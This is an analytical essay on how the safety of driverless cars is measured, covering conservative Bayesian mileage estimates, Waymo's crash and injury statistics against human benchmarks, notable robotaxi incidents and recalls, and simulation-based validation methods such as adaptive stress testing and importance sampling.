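A failure is also hard to recognise when the car prevents the outcome that would have revealed it. If a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records showing that such a monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. They found that even assessors who try to use these records cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

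### How prior evidence reduces the testing needed

The main reply to these large numbers is that developers already have evidence about a car before it reaches public roads, because they have designed, reviewed and simulated it and driven it on test tracks. If this work gives them good reason to expect the car to be safe, they need fewer miles to confirm it.

Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the car is ten times as deadly as human drivers, and otherwise believe it is ten times safer. At ten times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, the bad car would cause 2.18 deaths on average over 20 million miles and has an e^(−2.18), or 11.3 per cent, chance of causing none. The good car would cause 0.0218 and has a 97.8 per cent chance of causing none. If nobody dies, the probability that the car is the bad one falls to

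(0.1 × 0.113) / (0.1 × 0.113 + 0.9 × 0.978) ≈ 1.3 per cent.

The expected death rate, averaged over the two possibilities, falls from 9 per cent above the human rate to less than a quarter of the human rate. This large drop requires less than a tenth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

But the result depends on what the developers believed beforehand. In every row of this table, the alternative is still a car ten times safer than human drivers.

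| Possible bad car | Probability before the test | Probability after 20 million miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as deadly as human drivers | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ten times as deadly | 10% | 1.3% |
| Ten times as deadly | 50% | 10% |
| Twice as deadly | 10% | 6.8% |
| Exactly as deadly | 10% | 8.4% |

Twenty million miles without a failure is good evidence against a terrible car but not against a mediocre one. The impressive result in the worked example depends partly on the assumption that a bad car would be very bad. Developers who thought their most likely mistake was a car twice as deadly as human drivers would learn little from the same test.

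### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could defend a precise probability for every possible death rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires them to state only what they can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below some target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

Even a short test can lower the chance of failure that a cautious expert must assume. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, considers an expert who is 99 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000, but has no view about the other 1 per cent. Before any testing, the expert must allow for the possibility that the system always fails, and so cannot assume an overall chance of failure below about 1 per cent.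 After only 50 successful demands, that figure falls to 0.06 per cent, because a system that fails very often would almost certainly have failed by then.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to road deaths. Let H be the human death rate, ε the developer's target, and θ the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets the target. If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior has just two points. The car's death rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise practically equal to H. A car that barely meets its target gains the least credit from a clean record, and a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to expose. To be 95 per cent sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs

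n = [ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (H − ε)

miles without a death.

Zhao and colleagues take a target 100 times better than human drivers, so H − ε is 1.079 × 10⁻⁸. The required mileage, n, then depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence. With 90 per cent prior confidence, n is (2.944 − 2.197) divided by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸, which gives the 69 million miles mentioned earlier. With 10 per cent, the second logarithm is negative and n rises to 476 million. At 50 per cent, the second logarithm is zero and n is 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's answer. Above 95 per cent, the assessor needs no road test.

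Zhao and colleagues calculate that if one person dies during the driving, the cars must cover 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, a little over a third of the human rate. This assumes 90 per cent prior confidence in the target. A standard Bayesian calculation with a flat prior requires 1.15 billion miles.

The gap arises because, under the least favourable prior, a good car is now almost perfect. It causes one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate Zhao and colleagues allow, so a death is far more likely to have come from a bad car. This seems harsh, and the required mileage depends on that lower limit. If the limit were 10⁻¹² deaths per mile instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the same method would require about 2.2 billion miles.

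The method can also apply evidence from one software version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor had 90 per cent prior confidence in it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that it is no worse, it must drive about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 per cent, about 170 million. Developers who update their cars often would have to justify this confidence for each update.

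Less dangerous machines need far less evidence. Suppose an agricultural robot is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, and its makers are already 90 per cent confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. By the same formula, they need about 830 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 if they ignore that prior confidence.

### What could justify the prior

The figure of 69 million miles is useful only to someone who can justify 90 per cent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without relying on machine learning, because engineers can check these by conventional methods. Assessors could then find out how many similar subsystems, checked the same way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that anyone has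 yet justified such strong confidence, and say that ways of doing so need investigation.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, argue that tests must be combined with evidence about how developers built the car. They imagine a million cars that each drive for an hour a day. For the fleet to have only one catastrophic computer failure every 1,000 days, the cars must average a billion hours between such failures, and demonstrating that rate would take several billion hours of testing. Conventional safety engineering avoids depending on such a test by linking each stage of design to a written requirement and to tests of that requirement. Machine learning weakens those links because training data partly replace the requirements. Koopman and Wagner therefore also favour separate, simpler safety functions that engineers can develop conventionally.

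It is hard to say how much confidence this evidence justifies. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n of its previous projects. If an observer starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give the 90 per cent confidence in the examples above. But each success would have to be a system that had achieved the extreme reliability in question, which takes a vast amount of use to establish. The new project would also have to resemble the old ones. A company building its first driverless car has no such record. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry had not even collected figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false.

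Process evidence has worked where the requirement was modest. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler backup system that used no software. Regulators accepted that figure based on the development process and an extensive analysis of the code. After they had licensed the reactor, statistical tests of the software supported the figure with high confidence. A few thousand simulated demands are enough to check a claim of one failure in 1,000, but a developer who claims one death in 100 million miles cannot get a comparable check before release.

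## What driverless fleets have shown since 2016

Google's driverless-car project, which had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote, is now a taxi company called Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo attributes 92 million of those miles to Phoenix, 82 million to the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million to Los Angeles, 21 million to Austin and 9 million to Atlanta. At the pace Waymo reported earlier in 2026, more than four million miles a week, the fleet drives as far in six weeks as the hundred cars Kalra and Paddock imagined would in a year.

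No other operator has a public record comparable to Waymo's. Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which also quotes a Berkeley researcher who says censors remove posts about driverless cars crashing. In the United States, Zoox, Tesla and May Mobility run much smaller services. Federal rules require American operators to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo chooses to publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate a crash rate, so nearly all the evidence concerns that one company.

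### Crashes and injuries

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it must file with NHTSA and compares them with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same cities. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

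| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's totals imply about 183, 80 and 3 crashes in the three rows. The intervals here are based on the assumptions that those counts follow a Poisson distribution and that the human rates are exact, so they reflect random variation in the counts but not errors in the benchmark.

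The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. The smaller reduction makes sense because a car can do little to stop another driver from running into it. Understanding AI read Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

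Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.1 million miles, up to October 2023. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. A second paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles.

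The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Driverless-car companies report scrapes that no human driver would mention to the police. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 159 they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Of these, 64 involved Waymos with no driver.

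Those Waymos had driven about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. They had 14 crashes with known injuries, a rate 81 per cent below the human one (68 to 89 per cent). In seven more crashes, nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt. Even if all seven caused injuries, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 72 per cent below the human one.

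Insurance claims provide a third kind of evidence. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that in 25 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

### The 2016 thresholds

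Waymo's cars have now driven farther than any distance Kalra and Paddock gave for crashes or injuries. For deaths, the table uses the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles (NHTSA, 2026), which hardly changes Kalra and Paddock's distances.

| What the record must show | Miles needed | Waymo's position at 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate 20% below the human rate | 65 million | Passed |
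| Injury rate 20% below the human rate | 161 million | Passed in late 2025 |
| No deaths, to rule out the human death rate | 272 million | Less than a week's driving short, but people have died |
| Death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.7 billion | 3% of the way |
| Death rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 2% of the way |

The injury figures are only roughly comparable, because Kalra and Paddock counted injured people and Waymo counts crashes that injured somebody. This matters little in practice, because Waymo has had nearly twice the 96 injury crashes needed to measure a rate to within 20 per cent.

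If cars are 80 per cent safer than human drivers, the exact Poisson test needs only about 8 million miles of driving to show that their injury rate is lower. This helps explain why Kusano and colleagues could report a clear result at 7.1 million miles.

### Deaths

News and crash reports describe at least three deaths in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe rode into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right, fell into the path of another car and died in hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the third death, in August 2026, when an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him about nine metres into the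 lane of an empty Waymo.

None of the published accounts blames Waymo. Police arrested the Tesla driver in one crash and said nobody was at fault in the Dallas crash. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports that Brad Templeton, a former Waymo adviser, judged the company "apparently not at fault" in Tempe. The count may rise, because *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported on 16 November that a crash involving two Waymos had left one person with life-threatening injuries.

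The first two deaths fall within the 271 million miles. At the national rate, that distance would produce three deaths on average, and two or fewer 43 per cent of the time, so the record is compatible with cars as deadly as the average human driver. By the exact test, a fleet with two deaths needs 572 million miles to rule out the national rate, and a fleet with three needs 705 million. At four million miles a week, Waymo would reach 705 million in the summer of 2028, which would be enough only if there are no more deaths.

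This comparison is biased against Waymo. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the national rate divides that one death by the miles of both cars. Waymo's rate counts every death in a crash involving a Waymo but divides by Waymo's miles alone. A fairer comparison uses how often each human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash. Data from Teoh and colleagues give 2.2 such involvements per 100 million miles on ordinary streets in the cities they studied.

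At that rate, Waymo would have been in six fatal crashes by June 2026. By luck alone, it would have been in two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so the evidence falls just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is weaker still if the human rate in those cities has fallen since 2021–2024, as the national rate has.

Counting only deaths that Waymo caused gives a total of zero, and on that count the company passed the 272 million miles in early July 2026 if it kept up its pace. The national rate is a reasonable comparison because it also counts each death once, though it includes some deaths that no driver caused. But the result depends on judgements of fault, made largely from Waymo's own sensor data, and a car that stops in a bad place can help cause a crash without being legally at fault. The margin is also thin, since the distance would be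 303 million miles at the rate of 0.99 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), which covers the first quarter of the year.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it publishes them only within broader categories, such as "serious injury or worse". The 95 per cent reduction in that category does not establish that deaths have fallen too. Both fatal crashes meet Waymo's definition of the category, so they are probably two of the three crashes counted in it, whereas roughly one in ten such crashes among human drivers is fatal. Three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's serious crashes are more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers.

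### How much depends on the benchmark

In the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, Koopman warned that the human baseline varies with many factors and that companies have an incentive to choose one that makes their vehicles look safer. For San Francisco, for example, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, less than a fifth of that.

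Both figures are defensible. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its taxis operate and corrects for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues base theirs on the whole urban area and count only crashes the police recorded. They also exclude Waymo's trivial incidents, which Waymo itself counts if anyone alleges an injury.

Even if we deliberately use the less favourable figure for Waymo on each side, its injury crash rate is 55 per cent below that of human drivers (0.67 per million miles in Waymo's own broad count, against 1.49 in Teoh and colleagues). Removing only the correction for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's 82 per cent reduction to about 74 per cent. The size of the improvement is therefore quite uncertain, but it is hard to find a reasonable benchmark that eliminates it. This is the defenders' best argument, and the agreement between police records, insurance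 claims and the IIHS coding supports it.

It is less certain that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in every place and with every type of road user. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and it was 3 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The IIHS study also found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than the human rate, but this estimate is based on three crashes and has an interval from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. Waymo's larger and more recent data show nine injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

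Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since nobody inside can be hurt, and nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample had no occupants. But empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and the airbag figures show the same reduction as the injury figures.

None of the five cities gets much snow, and the comparisons exclude freeways. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the available figures for human mileage are annual averages. These gaps do not weaken the result for dry city streets, but extending it to Minneapolis in January would require some other reason to expect the cars to handle snow.

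A separate objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's cars would have 64 per cent fewer than they do, compared with 82 per cent fewer than the average. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis will want to compare them with the drivers they would replace, while an engineer deciding whether a crash was avoidable will compare the car with a good driver.

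Streetsblog NYC (2026) makes the weaker objection that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall between 2023 (2,896) and 2025 (2,907). In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every mile driven by a Waymo, so even perfect robotaxis would have made no visible difference to a city's injury total.

### Changing software and remote help

Many versions of the software drove the 271 million miles. Koopman argues that each update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the experience gathered before it, and that changes in the surroundings could do the same. Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they evaluate features such as automatic braking. That is true, but automatic braking usually has an attentive driver as a backup.

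A better defence is that, with a fleet this large, Waymo can detect a badly flawed update quickly. In a week of four million miles, its cars have about three injury crashes on average. A version that drove only as well as human drivers would have about fifteen, and the company would notice. This doesn't work for deaths, because at the national rate a version would cause one about every 23 weeks, and Waymo may have updated the software several times by then.

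The results have also stayed steady. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes at the end of 2025 and the same figure six months and 100 million miles later. Those miles make up more than a third of the total, so a marked deterioration would have changed the figure. This is evidence that the company updates its cars competently, but it is not a test of the next version.

NHTSA also changed its crash-reporting rules during the count, raising the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025. Totals of minor crashes are therefore hard to compare before and after that date, but operators must still report crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

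The record also covers cars that had human help available, and this help can fail. Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for advice in unusual situations. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan. According to the NTSB, the worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus. The school district had reported several such incidents since the start of the school year.

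Nobody crashed, so the incident does not appear in the injury figures. It fits Koopman's most important criticism, that safety involves more than a net rate of harm. A car that saves lives on average may still drive negligently around schoolchildren or move risk from one group of people to another. No amount of crash data can resolve this objection, because people may reasonably refuse to accept such behaviour even from a car with a good average.

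### The Cruise crash

In October 2023 Waymo's main competitor was Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. That month a human-driven car struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

Each part of the car's response was sensible on its own. Braking for a person in the road is right, and clearing the traffic lane after a collision usually is too. Pulling over became dangerous only because someone was under the car, and she was there only because another driver had hit her first. Cruise's cars had already been in many ordinary crashes. Teoh and colleagues list 38 from its driverless service in 2023 that a person might have reported to the police. Those crashes provide little evidence of how the cars would handle a combination of events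 that did not occur in any of them.

Cruise stopped driverless operations that month and later closed. Templeton attributes this partly to how the company dealt with regulators after the crash. The crash does not show that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers on average, because Cruise published too little mileage data for anyone to calculate a crash rate.

A similar sequence began in Dallas almost three years later, when Waymo had driven nearly 300 million miles. A Waymo car detected a pedestrian stepping into the road about 46 metres ahead and slowed from 24 mph to 5 mph before an SUV threw him against the car's side. The pedestrian died, but the car avoided Cruise's mistake by stopping at once and staying where it was.

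Staying still after a crash can also be the wrong response. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked and ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made the software more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened to Cruise. If so, the rule that was right in Dallas was wrong in a situation that differed by a detail few people would think to list as a test condition.

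Such problems have continued to appear in driverless fleets after release. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported a recall in June 2026, after several Waymos drove past ramp closures into construction sites. In April, Apollo Go's cars suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. These cars evidently did not fail independently of each other.

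### The 2016 conclusion ten years later

Waymo has shown that its cars cause far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they operate. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion was about test-driving before release, so this result does not refute it.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to the company's figures, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver that year. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Phoenix have about two injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.14 over 74,000 miles, so a clean record over that distance would have been little evidence that the cars were safe. Waymo also had years of supervised driving behind it, but a person at the wheel changes the outcome of the most dangerous situations.

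So Waymo had to rely on other evidence when it released the cars, as Kalra and Paddock said developers would. It now argues that its good record since then validates the process it used to decide they were ready. That is reasonable for injuries, since the process could have failed and evidently did not. But Cruise also judged its cars ready for the same streets, and nobody could have told the two companies apart by counting deaths beforehand.

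## Simulation and the search for failures

Before release, developers get much of their evidence from simulation. Waymo (2026) reports billions of simulated miles, and a computer can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. But nearly all of the 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would be uneventful in simulation too, so testers also choose to simulate the situations most likely to end badly.

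How testers should select scenarios depends on what they want to know. To find failures, they need one example of each, so that engineers can fix it. To estimate how often the car fails, they also need to know how common each failure is in real traffic. If testers stage 1,000 near-collisions and the car crashes in 50, they have up to 50 faults to investigate, but they still don't know how often the car would crash on the road.

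### Scenario-based testing

*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as evaluating a car on representative and dangerous traffic situations instead of on total mileage alone. Testers often write a scenario as a template with adjustable numbers. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used one in which a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. They varied the pedestrian's delay before setting off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the pause.

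Their software drew values for these three numbers, ran each case in a simulated copy of a real test track, and scored how far the car was from breaking a safety rule. The team used the scores to tell comfortable passes from narrow ones and to choose which cases to repeat on the track, where each test is slow and expensive.

The pedestrian always walked in a straight line at one metre per second, so no number of runs would have included a child who runs out or turns back. Testers can choose a template's values by t-way testing, at random or with a search algorithm, but every run still follows the template. The languages for writing templates also work best for roads, which have fixed layouts and traffic rules. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) finds them poorly suited to drones, which have to cope with gusts, animals and patchy satellite navigation.

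### Searching for the likeliest failure

An algorithm that searches for any crash will find useless ones, because another driver can always swerve into the car being tested at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

An ordinary simulation draws random events at each time step, such as another pilot's next manoeuvre. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm chooses these events instead, and its score for each one is the logarithm of that event's probability. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the total measures how likely the whole sequence is. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus, and any other run loses more points the further it was from failure. The algorithm learns from these scores which events to try next, and it needs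 no access to the inner workings of the system under test.

Lee and colleagues tried this on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when aircraft are on course to collide. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found such near misses in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

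With three aircraft, the search found near misses in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages about who should climb, and the system directed them all to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault, which is some evidence that the search finds real problems.

The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the search algorithm chose the pilots' manoeuvres. When other researchers simulated nearly six million encounters drawn at random from the same statistical model of air traffic, a later prototype had a near miss in 1.7 out of 10,000. Most of this thousandfold difference comes from the search.

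When the search finds nothing, testers cannot tell whether a near miss was impossible or the algorithm failed to find one. They also depend on the simulator to judge which failures are likely. Lee and colleagues gave the aircraft noise-free sensors and left out the early warnings that pilots receive before an instruction to climb or descend. They thought sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were even rarer in reality than in their model.

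A variant of the method compares two systems and rewards cases in which only one fails. From 27,000 simulated paths for each direction of the comparison, it found 28 near misses that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with its predecessor. A company that updates its cars every week could use this variant to look for situations that the latest update has made worse.

### Importance sampling

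Testers who want a failure rate can also simulate dangerous situations more often than they really occur, as long as they correct for this when counting crashes. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one real trip in 1,000, and the testers simulate a cut-in on half their runs. That is 500 times too often, so they count each crash that follows a cut-in as 1/500 of a crash. If 10,000 runs include 50 such crashes and no others, the 50 crashes count as 0.1, and the estimated rate is 0.1 crashes in 10,000 trips, or one in 100,000.

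This method is called importance sampling. If a run x has probability P(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, a crash in that run counts as P(x)/q(x). The testers add up these weights and divide by the total number of runs.

The potential reduction in the number of runs is very large. Suppose a failure has probability p = 10⁻⁶ per run. In N ordinary runs, testers expect Np failures, with a standard deviation of about √(Np), so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). A relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures, or 10⁸ runs.

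Now suppose that one test run in ten fails and that every failure has the same weight, which must then be 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵. Writing r for the share of test runs that fail, the relative error is

√((1 − r)/(rN)) = √(0.9/(0.1N)) = 3/√N.

This falls to 10 per cent at N = 900, about 110,000 times fewer runs than before.

Real schemes do worse because the weights are never equal. To make them equal, testers would have to make every kind of failure more common by the same factor, which requires knowing in advance what fails and how often.

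Suppose there is a second kind of failure, also with a probability of one in a million, and the testers leave it as rare as it is in real traffic. The true failure rate is then two in a million. But the second kind has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in 900 runs, so the testers will almost always report a rate of about one in a million. They will also believe their error is about 10 per cent, even though they have missed half the failures.

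If the second kind does appear, it has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 1/900, more than 500 times the true rate. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but here that is only because a rare, large overestimate balances the usual underestimate.

Long runs make the weights even more uneven, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every moment. If the ratio is either 0.8 or 1.25 at each of 100 moments, the weight can range from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁹.

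One remedy is to learn the distribution of failures and sample from it. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce sequences of sensor errors that lead to collisions, roughly in proportion to how often they would occur. The demonstration so far covers only one car and one other vehicle at an intersection.

### Dense reinforcement learning

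The best-known application to driving is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023 by Feng, Sun and colleagues. They filled a simulated road with drivers who mostly behave like those in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one nearby driver will make a hostile move, such as cutting in. At all other moments, the traffic is normal and the ratio is 1, which limits how much the weights vary.

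The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In an early experiment, standard reinforcement learning made no progress because critical moments were so rare that the rest of the data obscured them. The team then discarded the uncritical moments, more than 99 per cent of the total, and joined the remaining ones together, which is why the method is called "dense".

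In simulated 400-metre trips on a two-lane highway, the car crashed on 1.6 trips in ten million in normal traffic and on 3.2 trips in a thousand in hostile traffic. Measuring the crash rate to within 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence would take 190 million trips (roughly 47 million miles) with plain sampling. The new method took an average of 91,000 trips (roughly 23,000 miles), about 2,100 times fewer.

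These results also show what unequal weights cost. If all the crashes had carried the same weight, the team would have needed only

(1.645/0.3)² × (1 − 0.00321)/0.00321 ≈ 9,300 trips,

where 1.645 is the bell-curve value for 90 per cent confidence. The method took about ten times as many, which is still very good.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real car, running open-source software, on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car sensed. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Plain sampling would have taken more than 20 million tests on each, so the speed-up was over 100,000-fold. These figures exclude the simulation needed to train the hostile drivers.

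In one version of the training, the team let the network learn from traffic that it was itself making more hostile. The resulting tests underestimated the crash rate, even though the simulated car had crashed more and more often during training, which looked like progress. The team found the error by comparing the results with 234 million ordinary trips. Testers could not make that comparison for a car that crashes too rarely for plain sampling to measure its crash rate.

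### What simulators leave out

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased in the sense that, on average, the estimates match the results of plain sampling in the same simulated traffic. Real traffic may contain things that the simulated traffic does not. If a simulator never produces a flood, P(x) is zero for every flood, and reweighting cannot correct the omission. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides a driving scenario into six layers, but they mainly vary two, the shape of the road and the moving vehicles. They leave weather and temporary changes to the road, among other things, for later work.

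A simulator is in effect a theory of the car's surroundings. Testers can run the car's actual software in it without a theory of how the software decides. But they must know how everything else behaves, and they understand some parts of the world much better than others.

Simulators can be excellent when the physics is familiar. In *Review of existing literature and identification of digital solutions*, a report for the European aviation safety regulator, Pedrioli (2023) finds that even fairly simple simulations are very reliable for known types of aircraft, though they may not suit novel ones. Pedrioli also describes a simulation of airliner seats that could cut the number of certification tests by 50 to 70 per cent.

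Yet a simulation with good physics can still leave out part of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues used adaptive stress testing when they simulated their satellite's pointing controller, but they discovered an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands only when they connected the flight processor. They also learned that the software was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle in between.

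Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, measured how many real failures a simulator can miss. They tested a robot arm that pushes a block to a target and a small racing car that follows a set path. For each machine, they simulated hundreds of starting conditions many times with different amounts of noise, then used the results to predict which of 20 real runs would fail.

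| Real runs predicted correctly | Simulation only | Simulation plus 20–30 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, failures | 11% | 89% |
| Robot arm, successes | 91% | 82% |
| Racing car, failures | 36% | 100% |
| Racing car, successes | 100% | 100% |

The simulator for the arm ignored the limits of its reach, and the one for the car ignored how the tyres slip sideways at speed. The missing failures came from these effects, so more simulation would not have found them. A handful of real runs evidently added far more than another thousand simulated ones could have, though the samples are small (the arm's percentages fit nine failures and eleven successes) and both simulators were deliberately simple.

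Fremont and colleagues built a much more detailed simulator from laser scans and photographs of the track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, where the car once hit the pedestrian dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track. So simulation was a good guide to which tests were worth running. But about one in fifteen of the cases that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track, and an error anywhere near that size would be far larger than a simulated failure probability of one in a million.

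### Learned simulators

Developers have begun to use world models as simulators. These neural networks learn from recordings to generate what a car's sensors would detect next, depending on what the car does. In February 2026 Waymo announced one it had built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, Waymo can simulate things its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant or a flooded street with floating furniture.

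This is the best reply so far to the objection about missing situations, because the simulator is no longer limited to what programmers have modelled or what one company's cars have recorded. But engineers still have to think to request an elephant, and simulating one does not show how often cars meet elephants, which engineers would need to know to estimate a failure rate. Waymo's announcement also includes no measurement of how closely the simulated results match real ones.

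Ten weeks later, on 20 April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached an impassable flooded road, slowed and drove in, The Next Web (2026) reported. NHTSA's recall letter (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. According to the filing quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

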